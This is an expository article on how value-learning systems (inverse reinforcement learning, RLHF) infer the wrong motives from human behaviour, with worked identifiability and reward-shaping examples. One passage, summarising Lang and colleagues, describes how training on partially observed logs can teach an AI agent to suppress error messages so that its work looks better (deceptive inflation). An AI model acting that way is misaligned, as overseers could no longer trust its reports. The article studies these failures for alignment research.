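# Motive misattribution: how systems that learn values from human behaviour infer the wrong reasons

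## What it means to learn a motive from behaviour, and to get it wrong

Motive misattribution means inferring a reason that fits a person's behaviour but is not the reason the person had. People often do this to one another. AI systems can do it too, because many of them learn what people want from records of what people do, such as how they drive, which of two answers they pick, and what they click on. The error matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human values, because a system can make it and still predict behaviour very well.

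The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who would like the last apple in the fruit basket but leaves it because taking the last piece of fruit is rude. She might also have left it because she disliked apples, was full, or thought this one had gone soft. A system that watched her through twenty such dinners and concluded that she dislikes apples would still predict the twenty-first correctly. It would make its first wrong prediction when the host added an orange to the basket and Erna took the apple, which was no longer the last piece of fruit. If the system did her shopping, the error would have affected her much earlier, because it would have stopped buying apples.

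In an essay on the pitfalls of learning values from behaviour, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans show how the wrong motive can predict behaviour better than the right one. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but a small error in how it connects the tasks to the goal can push its accuracy below 99%. A procedure that keeps whichever model predicts best will then keep the wrong one. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed. Someone who studies to pass an exam presumably studies differently from someone who studies for fun, so the correct motive should predict the details better. They think this is reasonable but not safe to count on. Linguistic theory holds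 that sentences have a tree structure, for example, but language models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models that used it.

### From behaviour to values

Of the three routes that most systems take to learn from people, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the one that looks for motives explicitly. It uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function, which is a rule that gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell. They say it is appealing because nobody knows how to write down the reward function for cleaning a table, but plenty of people can clean one while a machine records them.

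The inference runs backwards through a model of choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe the standard recipe as inverting a decision-making process. The researcher begins with a set of candidate reward functions and a prior probability for each, computes how a person with each candidate reward would behave, and raises the probability of the candidates whose predicted behaviour matches the record:

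P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

The middle term holds every assumption about how people act on what they want. Researchers use "planner" for the process, rational or not, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. IRL is now used outside the laboratory. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

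Imitation learning does not try to infer motives. The system learns a policy, a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation, directly from examples of situations paired with actions. It need not assume that the demonstrator chose well, and it may not represent a motive at all, which protects it from inferring the wrong one. But the policy can fail when conditions change. Steinhardt and Evans point out that copying the drivers of the 1930s is poor preparation for a self-driving car, because the situations and the available actions have changed. Rawat and Rust make the same point with Danish car taxes. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past purchases are very little help in predicting what buyers would do under a low tax. Economists therefore estimated what Danish car owners want, then simulated how owners with those wants would respond to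 tax rates the country had not tried. Inferring motives is useful because it allows predictions like these, but mistakes about motives are hard to catch because people rely on the inferred motive precisely where they have no behaviour to check it against.

The third route uses pairwise choices. People compare two outputs, such as two chatbot answers to the same question, and pick the better one. Engineers fit a reward model to predict these picks, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly on it. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Engineers often treat clicks on a news feed similarly, and many recommender systems are built on the assumption that the item a user engages with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

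Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off can all be described as choices, often implicit, that a person makes from a set of options in a way that depends on the reward. As *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) explains, the set is known for a comparison, where it is the two items on the screen. For a demonstration, the system has to guess the set, which is much larger because it includes everything the person could have done instead.

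### The two choice formulas

Nobody chooses the best option every time, so researchers need a rule that allows for error. The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality after a formula in statistical physics:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and value(a) is the total reward they can expect from taking it and continuing from there. The constant β, which *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls the rationality constant, sets how reliably the person chooses the better action. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows their choices approach optimality. With two options worth 2 and 1, a person with β = 1 takes the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so about 95% of the time.

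For a choice between two answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the same rule gives exp(βr(A)) divided by exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)). Dividing top and bottom by the numerator leaves an expression in which only the difference between the rewards appears. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so engineers can set β to 1 and let the rewards absorb the scale:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

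Most reward models use a formula that converts how often people prefer one response to another into a difference in reward. If people pick A over B 88% of the time, the fitted reward for A is about 2 higher than for B. The formula does not include their reasons. They might have preferred A for its accuracy, length, friendly tone or flattery, and the fitted model will go on rewarding whichever features it uses to produce that gap.

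The formula's second weakness is that it treats errors as random, and as rarer when more is at stake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that human errors are often systematic: people respond to how a question is framed, fear losses more than they value equal gains, and misjudge small probabilities. Each of these errors leans in a consistent direction, so more data does not average it out. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the objection to all the common models of the link between preferences and behaviour. They are much simpler than the real link, so all of them are misspecified, meaning that they do not match it. How much damage a given mismatch does is an open question.

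### Four forms of the error

It helps to separate the ways in which a system can end up with the wrong reason.

1. The wrong feature gets the credit. People pick the more accurate of two answers, the accurate answers also tend to be longer, and the reward model learns to pay for length.
2. A mistake passes for a desire. Someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, and the system infers that resetting passwords is the goal.
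3. A belief, or a piece of private information, passes for a desire. Someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, and the system infers a fondness for walks.
4. A constraint or a duty passes for a desire. Erna leaves the last apple, and the system infers that she dislikes apples.

A system can credit the wrong motive even when the person chose well and the system models the choice correctly. This happens when two features always occur together in the data, so the choices don't show which one the person cared about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the difference matters because a preference records only that one option beat another, and without the reasons behind it nobody can say how it should extend to options the person has not seen.

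Systems confuse mistakes, beliefs and duties with desires for a different reason, which is that they have a wrong model of how the person plans or of the person's circumstances. The password and café examples come from Steinhardt and Evans. They also describe Alice, who cares about a tedious paper she has to write but puts it off day after day and finishes it on the last possible day. A system that assumes she is rational grows confident that she does not care about the paper. Private information can mislead a system in the opposite direction, because someone who knows more than the system assumes may follow a plan that looks senseless but is the best one available. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine addressed this problem by trying to infer people's beliefs about how the world responds to their actions, instead of assuming that those beliefs are correct. Physical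 constraints can also mislead a system. If it assumes a person could have done something that was impossible for them, it may infer that they place a high value on not doing it.

Behaviour alone does not show the reason for it. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. The recorded action is the same in all three cases, but only in the last did the person want what the drug actually does.

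### Duty, and Sen's objection to revealed preference

The confusion of duty with desire is the oldest, since economists encountered it decades before anyone built a reward model. The theory of revealed preference began as an attempt to do economics without talking about minds. If a person chooses x when y is available, the theory counts x as preferred to y. The person fails its main test of rationality, the weak axiom, if they choose y on another occasion when x is also available. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that IRL and RLHF both inherit this approach when they infer preferences more or less directly from choices.

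The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attacked revealed preference theory in a lecture published as *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). His main objection was that satisfying the preference a choice reveals need not leave the person better off, as *Preference, Deliberation and Satisfaction* (2006) summarises it. Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment, set out in Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, shows why. A person who helps a friend out of sympathy feels better when the friend does, so helping still serves the helper's own welfare. A person who acts from commitment does so because they think they ought to, sometimes leaving themselves worse off. Suppose a nurse volunteers for the Christmas shift each year because somebody has to. A scheduling system that learns from choices will wrongly infer that the nurse likes working at Christmas,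 and assign them the New Year shift as well.

Sen (1993) also argued, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, that we cannot tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Erna takes nothing when the basket holds only an apple, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. This breaks the weak axiom, because she could have taken either the apple or nothing both times, but anyone who knows about her manners sees no inconsistency.

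The noisy choice rule does not solve this problem. Under that rule, the odds of Erna choosing an apple over nothing are exp(β(r(apple) − r(nothing))), whatever else is in the basket. No value of β makes her reliably refuse the apple at one dinner and reliably take it at the next. If the data contain equal numbers of both dinners, the best fit under the rule is that she is indifferent between an apple and no apple, and the effect of her manners is treated as noise.

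A defender of the standard theory can reply that the options were badly described. If we split "take an apple" into "take the last piece of fruit" and "take one of several pieces", an ordinary reward function fits Erna's choices. *Revealed Preference and External Reference* (Dowding, 2002) answers Sen in roughly this way. It accepts that one has to look at people's motivations to judge their consistency, but still defends standard choice theory. The repair works, but somebody has to know or guess that taking the last piece matters before the system can represent it. Even then, the record does not show whether Erna cares about the other guests or about what they think of her.

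Some economists would deny that there is any motive to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Gul and Pesendorfer as saying that standard economics "does not address mental processes", and on that view a preference is only a summary of choices. This position is coherent for describing a market, but it is much less suited to building an assistant, which will use the summary to act on a person's behalf in situations the person never faced.

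### Measuring an error without the right answer

Researchers can't directly count how often systems infer the wrong reason, because nobody can look up a real person's true reward function. Accurate predictions of fresh choices don't show that a system has inferred the right reason, as the example of the 99 days of boring work showed. Asking people doesn't solve the problem either, as Chan and colleagues explain. Suppose researchers paired each person's behaviour with their reward function and tested whether a system could infer one from the other. They would first have to get the reward functions by inferring them from behaviour or by asking, and both methods rest on assumptions about how people's biases affect what they do and say. If those assumptions were wrong, the reward functions would be wrong too, and the test would not reveal it.

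Researchers therefore work with substitutes, such as simulated people. Chan and colleagues, for example, wrote the reward functions of their simulated humans, so they knew the right answers. They gave each human a particular bias and checked how well inference recovered the reward. This method gives no assurance that real people resemble the simulated ones, because real people have several biases at once, in unknown proportions, and some of those biases have yet to be discovered.

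Another substitute is to plant the cause, either by pairing a known feature with the preferred answers in the training data or by editing one property of an answer and holding the rest fixed. The experimenter then tests whether the reward model responds to it. This works on real models. It can show that a model is misled by a given cue, and how strongly, but it gives little evidence of how often such cues occur in ordinary data. A planted cue is also likely to be cleaner than any that occurs naturally.

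The remaining option is to audit a model's reasons against the reasons people give for their own actions. This comes closest to the question, but it assumes that people's stated reasons are the real ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, according to some psychological theories, the reasons people give typically justify their actions rather than cause them. They add that an AI system may still need to learn these reasons if the aim is to act on grounds that people would stand behind. That may well be the better aim for an assistant, but a mismatch would then show only that the model missed the justification the person would offer, not whether it found their actual motive.

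## Mathematical results: many motives fit the same behaviour, even for a rational person

Even if a system knew the exact probability of everything a person might do in every situation, and the person planned perfectly apart from the random slips that noisy rationality allows for, many different reward functions would fit the person's behaviour exactly. Some of them would give badly wrong predictions once circumstances changed. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, so what a person wants is not identifiable from behaviour alone.

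*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the cost function a controller was minimising by watching it act optimally. Ng and Russell ran into the same difficulty in their 2000 paper. In the extreme case, a reward function gives every action the same reward, which makes all behaviour optimal. From the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell picked the one under which the observed behaviour beat its alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but there is no particular reason to expect a person's real motives to be the ones with the widest margin.

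Assuming noisy rationality rules out the constant reward in most cases, because someone who valued everything equally would act more or less at random. Many other wrong answers still fit the behaviour.

### What a record of behaviour reveals

The value in the noisy choice rule has two parts, what an action brings now and what it leads to. Write r(s,a) for the reward of taking action a in situation s, and V(s′) for the value of being in the next situation, s′, and carrying on from there. The long-run value of the action is

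Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

where E averages over the situations the action might lead to. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count: at γ = 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 90% of the same reward now. (Economists often write it as β, which already stands for the rationality constant here.) If we set the rationality constant to 1, the noisy choice rule makes the probability π(a|s) of each action proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), and so

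log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

Suppose a commuter takes the train on 90% of mornings and drives on the rest. The logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the train's long-run value is 2.2 higher than the car's. We can infer only this gap from the commuter's choices, not the value of either option on its own, or how much of the gap comes from enjoying the train and how much from arriving at work rested.

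Cao and colleagues count how many numbers a policy leaves undetermined. With n situations and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each situation. With 10 situations and 4 actions, the system has to work out 40 rewards from 30 numbers.

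This count holds only if the system already knows the person's discount factor and what they expect each action to lead to. Rawat and Rust treat both as unknown. In the example, the discount factor adds one unknown and the expectations add 360, since each of the 40 pairs of situation and action has nine free probabilities. The system must then infer 401 unknowns from the same 30 numbers.

One of the rewards that fit is always available, whatever the person does. It is the logarithm of the policy itself:

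r̂(s,a) = log π(a|s)

For the commuter, this gives the train a reward of about −0.1 and the car about −2.3. Under this reward the value of every future situation is zero, so the commuter has no reason to look ahead. Choosing by immediate reward alone reproduces the 90% and the 10% exactly. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. Its explanation is circular, because it infers how much people like the train from how often they take it, then uses that liking to explain why they take it.

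Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly assume the demonstrator does not look ahead, the same assumption that lets the trivial reward fit the behaviour.

### Reward shaping

There is a recipe for producing the other rewards that fit. Choose any number h(s) for each situation, and change the reward to

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Each step's reward now includes a discounted bonus for the situation it leads to, minus a term for the one it leaves. Over a sequence of steps, these almost entirely cancel. Arriving in the second situation adds γh(s₁), and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount after discounting. Only the h(s₀) subtracted for leaving the starting point remains. It doesn't depend on what the person does next, so every plan loses the same amount and the best plan is still the best. Noisy choices don't change either, because Q(s,a) falls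 by h(s) for every action in situation s, so the differences between actions stay the same. Researchers call this potential-based reward shaping, a term from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. The trivial reward is the special case in which h(s) is the person's own long-run value V(s).

For example, suppose three places, A, B and C, lie in a line, and a walker can go forward or stay put. Reaching C gives a reward of 10 and ends the walk, nothing else gives a reward, and γ = 0.9. Let h(B) = 5 and h(A) = h(C) = 0.

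| Place | Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | go to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 |
| A | stay | 0 | 0 |
| B | go to C | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| B | stay | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |

Under the true reward, the walk from A is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the shaped reward it is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5, which is also 9. Both rewards make the walker go straight to C. But under the shaped reward, setting out from A seems to be worth 4.5 in itself, as if the walker enjoyed it.

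If the path is then blocked, so that "go" leads from A back to A, the true reward for setting out is 0, and a walker who knows about the block has no reason to go. A system that has learned the shaped reward will keep setting out, because each attempt earns 4.5. Under that reward, the blocked path is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, five times as much as the open one.

The failure depends on how the system stores the reward. As Rawat and Rust note, the 1999 paper attached the bonus to each transition, meaning each move from one situation to another. A system that did this would recalculate the bonus for a move from A to A as 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and stop favouring that move. Our system stored a bonus of 4.5 for the action "go from A", which was correct only while that action led to B.

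Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which this mattered. Fu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated four-legged "ant", then disabled two of its legs. An ant trained by a standard imitation method, whose reward signal depended on how the original body moved, failed completely. Fu and colleagues' method fits a shaping term separately so that the remaining reward can carry over to a new body. With that reward, the ant learned to crawl. The researchers' proof that the method recovers the true reward covers only cases where the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the situation, not on the action. In other cases the separation is approximate.

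Shaping is also the only way to change the reward without changing the person's noisy behaviour, given their expectations and discount factor, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) state in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and stresses that it holds however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to very general sets of situations and actions, with the important exception that behaviour puts no limits on the rewards of situations the person never reaches.

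### Beliefs and desires trade off

The results so far assume that the system is given the person's expectations. Without them, a strong desire and a weak belief can explain the same choice as a weak desire and a strong belief.

Take the person from the previous section who walks to a café that has closed. Suppose they go on 73% of mornings. If staying at home is worth 0, then going must be worth 1. At least three explanations give exactly this number:

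- They are sure the café is open, coffee is worth 3 to them, and the walk costs them 2.
- They think there is an even chance that it is open, coffee is worth 6, and the walk costs 2.
- They know it is closed, and enjoy the walk by 1.

Observing more mornings would not distinguish these explanations, but telling the person that the café has closed would help. Under either coffee explanation, going would then be worth −2, and they would set out on about 12% of mornings. If they walk for pleasure, they would still go on 73%.

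Patience trades off against desire in the same way. If a prize arrives next year, someone who values it at 12 and discounts by a factor of 0.75 will treat it exactly like someone who values it at 10 and discounts by 0.9, since its present value is 9 for both.

Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The analyst can then estimate those probabilities from data and treat the beliefs as known. This is a strong assumption, and when it is false it leads directly to motive misattribution. Because the café really is closed, a system that assumes correct beliefs has to reject both coffee explanations and conclude that the person likes walking.

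Sometimes a person's desire is easier to identify than their beliefs. In a study of professional tennis players cited by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues (2025) could safely assume that a server wants to win the game. They fixed the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and used the players' choices of serve direction to infer what the players believed about their chances. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

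A learned reward can also reflect anything else that affects a choice but is missing from the record. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that this can happen with beliefs and constraints. Hospital records that leave out what a doctor saw can mislead a system similarly.

### Assumptions that break the tie

A system can identify a single reward if it starts with some outside knowledge. Usually, the analyst already knows the reward for one action in each situation, called an anchor action. There is one free number for each of the n situations, and n anchors are enough to fix them all. In the walking example, suppose we know staying put is worth 0. The shaped reward gives −0.5 for staying at B, so we can rule that reward out.

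An anchor is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. A second walker could enjoy setting out (4.5), dislike standing at B (−0.5), and value the final step at 5, and still behave exactly like the first. An analyst who assumes that staying put is worth 0 will infer the wrong motive and wrongly predict that this walker loses interest when the path is blocked. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because the model fits perfectly whether the anchor is right or wrong.

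Some anchors are much easier to defend than others. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose study Rawat and Rust review, looked at people reading fiction in paid instalments. They assumed that a reader who gives up on a story gets nothing further from it, good or bad. This let them separate the pleasure of the current episode from the hope that later ones would be better. Van der Laan and colleagues showed that an analyst can use the average reward over several actions instead of the reward of one particular action, provided the analyst knows that average for every situation.

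Another restriction is that rewards depend only on the situation, never on the action. This would also rule out the shaped reward in the walk, which gives 4.5 for going from A and nothing for staying there. According to the lecture note, this restriction settles the reward up to a constant only if actions differ enough in where they lead. Otherwise some shaped rewards still satisfy it. The restriction is also often false. Economists usually want the reward to account for drawbacks of the action itself, such as the price of a ticket or the effort of a climb.

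Cao and colleagues proved that a system doesn't need such assumptions if it observes behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments. In each environment, the reward equals the logarithm of the observed policy plus terms that depend on the unknown long-run values. Setting the two expressions equal removes the reward and leaves one equation for each action in each situation, with two unknown values per situation. With 10 situations and 4 actions, that is 40 equations for 20 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. The blocked path illustrates this, since the two walkers behave differently only once it is closed.

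The second environment can be the same place with a person who has a different discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analysed that case further, along with cases of two and three experts in different environments. With only one person, a deadline can serve the same purpose, because only immediate rewards matter on the last day, while earlier choices also reflect the future. Cao and colleagues showed that this can identify the reward if it stays the same throughout, the system knows what the end is worth, and the person's options are varied enough.

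How much the two environments differ matters a good deal in practice. Suppose the path from A is nearly always open, and "go" leads back to A only 1% of the time. The advantage of going over staying is then 0.899 under the true reward and 0.904 under the shaped one. Real choices are noisy, so detecting a difference this small would take an enormous number of them. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that when two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

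The theorem also needs the reward to be the same in both environments. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory, but it is harder to find in everyday life. People in different places may well want different things, and what a person wants may change after they move.

When a researcher controls the environment, the remaining problem is the cost of demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a robotics lab that can cheaply change an object's weight or friction but has to pay a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations wherever they would be most informative about the parts that are still uncertain. In simulations, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five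 times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The main analysis assumes that the expert acts optimally with a known amount of noise. Departures from this assumption add a proportional error, and unknown irrationality is an even harder problem.

A system can also keep every reward that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for groups of imperfect demonstrators. The system needs an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and it discards any reward under which a demonstrator would exceed that limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set. But a reward that is the same for everything always fits, as it did in 2000, because nobody falls short under it. Kim and colleagues need additional rules to avoid ending up with it.

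### Predictions that survive

Some predictions are reliable even when the reward is not identified. Van der Laan and colleagues showed that every reward that fits the behaviour gives the same difference in value between two plans, provided that actions have the same effects as before and the discount factor stays the same. In the walk, setting out at once is worth 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 more than waiting one turn under both rewards. The trivial reward, log π(a|s), also gives the right differences, so an analyst who only needs to compare plans can use it without identifying the motive.

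Both rewards also lead to the same prediction about what the person would do if an option were removed. Suppose the walker can no longer step from B to C and has to stay at B after reaching it. Under the true reward, the walker now gains nothing by setting out. Under the shaped reward, setting out still earns 4.5, but every turn spent at B then earns −0.5, for a discounted total of −5. Discounting that total by the one step it takes to reach B gives −4.5, which exactly cancels the gain. The system therefore correctly predicts that the walker no longer has a preference about whether to set out.

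It was wrong about the blocked path because "go" was still available there but led somewhere new. A shop can therefore predict fairly well what customers will buy when it drops a product, as long as the model of choice is right and nothing else changes. To predict how drivers will respond to a new road layout, a city needs to know more about what they want, because the same turn will now take them somewhere else.

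### Comparisons pooled from many people

In theory, pairwise comparisons can avoid some of these problems. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues for a person who compares complete sequences of events and follows the noisy choice rule. Each choice frequency gives the difference in total reward between two sequences, so unlimited comparisons determine every total up to a single added constant. Shaping may still leave the rewards of individual steps undetermined, but it cannot change which behaviour is best in that environment. The result requires that the choices come from one reward function and that the person sees everything that happened. RLHF often fails to meet either condition.

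Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examined what happens when choices come from several reward functions. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is equally likely to come up.

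Suppose 60% of raters rank three chatbot answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

The reward model will rank them B, A, C, an order that no rater holds. Under the standard formula, the best-fitting reward for B is about 0.3 higher than for A, which implies that 58% of people would choose B over A, when in fact 60% choose A. The ranking also depends on which answers the engineers included. If they had left C out, the model would have ranked A first.

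B may still be a sensible answer to give, since nobody ranks it last, but it is a mistake to treat the fitted reward as a description of what any one person wants. Fitting a single reward in this way can also encourage people to misreport. If the 60% pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and their favourite would win. Raters would then appear in the data to dislike B more than they do.

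Pooling can also hide how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose including the information has a value of −1 for each of the well-off 80% of users and 10 for each of the others. The average value is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If the value for the others were only 2, the average would be −0.4. The comparisons are the same in both cases, because 80% of users prefer to leave the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank options by their average value from comparisons like these. But they found conditions in which the standard method ranks them correctly, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation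 to every option independently.

They then tested the idea on a public set of chatbot comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model did not receive the instruction that applied to each pair. They tested the model on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which answers were helpful, so dropping the helpfulness half would not solve the problem.

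Their alternative was a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores. A wide range is a sign that hidden context matters. When they judged answers by the low end of the range, one version of the model ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues studied the other condition. Their raters have a single, stable reward function but see only part of what the AI system did, and fill in the rest from their beliefs. If the engineers train the system as though the raters had seen everything, the system learns how good its behaviour looks to the raters.

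In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages, and a rater reads the log. When the log contains no message about an installation, the rater has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. A rater who is not suspicious enough will prefer this log to one that shows a failure, so training will teach the agent to hide errors, which they call deceptive inflation. If an overly suspicious rater takes a missing message to mean that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that the rater would rather not read. They call this overjustification. They proved that, when the same events always produce the same log, an agent that is optimal under such training but not under the true reward must show at least one of these two faults compared with a truly optimal agent.

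Lang and colleagues proved that working out what the raters believe and correcting for it is not always enough to identify what they value. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. The rater's choices then reveal only the average value of the two cases. If that average is 6, the rater might value both at 6, or might value the honest installation at 0 and the one with suppressed errors at 12. Nobody would hold the second view, but no comparison of logs can exclude it, and a system that inferred it would suppress errors whenever it could. This ambiguity can make the wrong behaviour look best even in the environment where the system learned, whereas reward shaping leaves the best behaviour the same as long as the environment does not change.

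The repair works in other cases, such as the example with the long logs, where the raters' choices and beliefs together contain enough information to recover the true values. Lang and colleagues tried four settings with simulated raters. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that took the raters' beliefs into account found it in three settings, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They gave their system the simulated raters' exact beliefs. Somebody would have to estimate the beliefs of real raters, but small errors in the estimate have only a limited effect when no ambiguity remains.

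## Mathematical results: observation alone cannot tell a mistake from a desire

The repairs in the previous section depended on knowing how a person turns wants into actions. For example, observing a person in two environments can identify their reward only if they are noisily rational in both. Real people procrastinate, forget and misjudge odds, and watching them for longer or in more environments does not let a system work out both how they err and what they want.

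### One behaviour, any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this by describing a person as a pair, (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, which contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and lapses of will. Together they produce the policy:

π = p(R)

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows a person's policy exactly, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and would learn nothing more by watching. It only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Similarly, someone who knows only that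 two numbers add up to 10 can't work out the first, because the second can make up the difference for any value.

Suppose Omar sets his alarm for 6:30 on workdays, presses snooze until 7:00 and misses his bus. Most people would say that he wants to catch the bus but is weak-willed when half asleep. At least four other explanations fit just as well:

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Omar |
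|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: sensible, but weak when half asleep | Catching the bus is good | He wants to catch the bus and fails |
| Indifferent: produces this behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and presses snooze anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to press snooze at exactly these moments, and succeeds |
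| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates pressing snooze, and always does what he hates most |
| Reversed: the ordinary planner, fed the opposite of his reward | Catching the bus is bad | He wants to miss the bus, plans as if he wanted to catch it, then weakens |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate. The greedy one resembles the trivial estimator in the previous section, which also explained people's actions as things they liked doing. All five explanations correctly predict what Omar would do, even in situations he has never faced. Closing a path revealed which of the two walkers enjoyed setting out, but no change to Omar's surroundings would reveal which of these explanations is right.

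Armstrong and Mindermann relate this to Hume's argument that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is. In the standard method for inferring rewards, P(behaviour | reward) is an average over all possible planners, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone has to choose those weights before looking at any behaviour.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose an assistant has to act for Omar without knowing which explanation is right. Its regret is the true reward of the best available plan minus that of the plan it chose. If he wants to catch the bus, let the best plan be worth 10 and the worst 0. An assistant whose plan is worth 7 then has a regret of 3. If he wants to miss the bus, all the values change sign, so the best plan is worth 0, the assistant's plan is worth −7, and its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 whichever plan the assistant chooses, so at least one must be 5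 or more.

Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues (2017) the general result that for every policy, there is a reward function under which the regret is at least half the worst possible regret. This means that behaviour alone cannot rule out regret this high, though it does not mean that systems will usually do so badly.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to personal archives of any length. Suppose that two possible worlds would produce identical archives, but the person prefers a different action in each. The system's chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds cannot add up to more than 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Reliable statements from the person, experiments, or a justified limit on which worlds are possible can distinguish the two.

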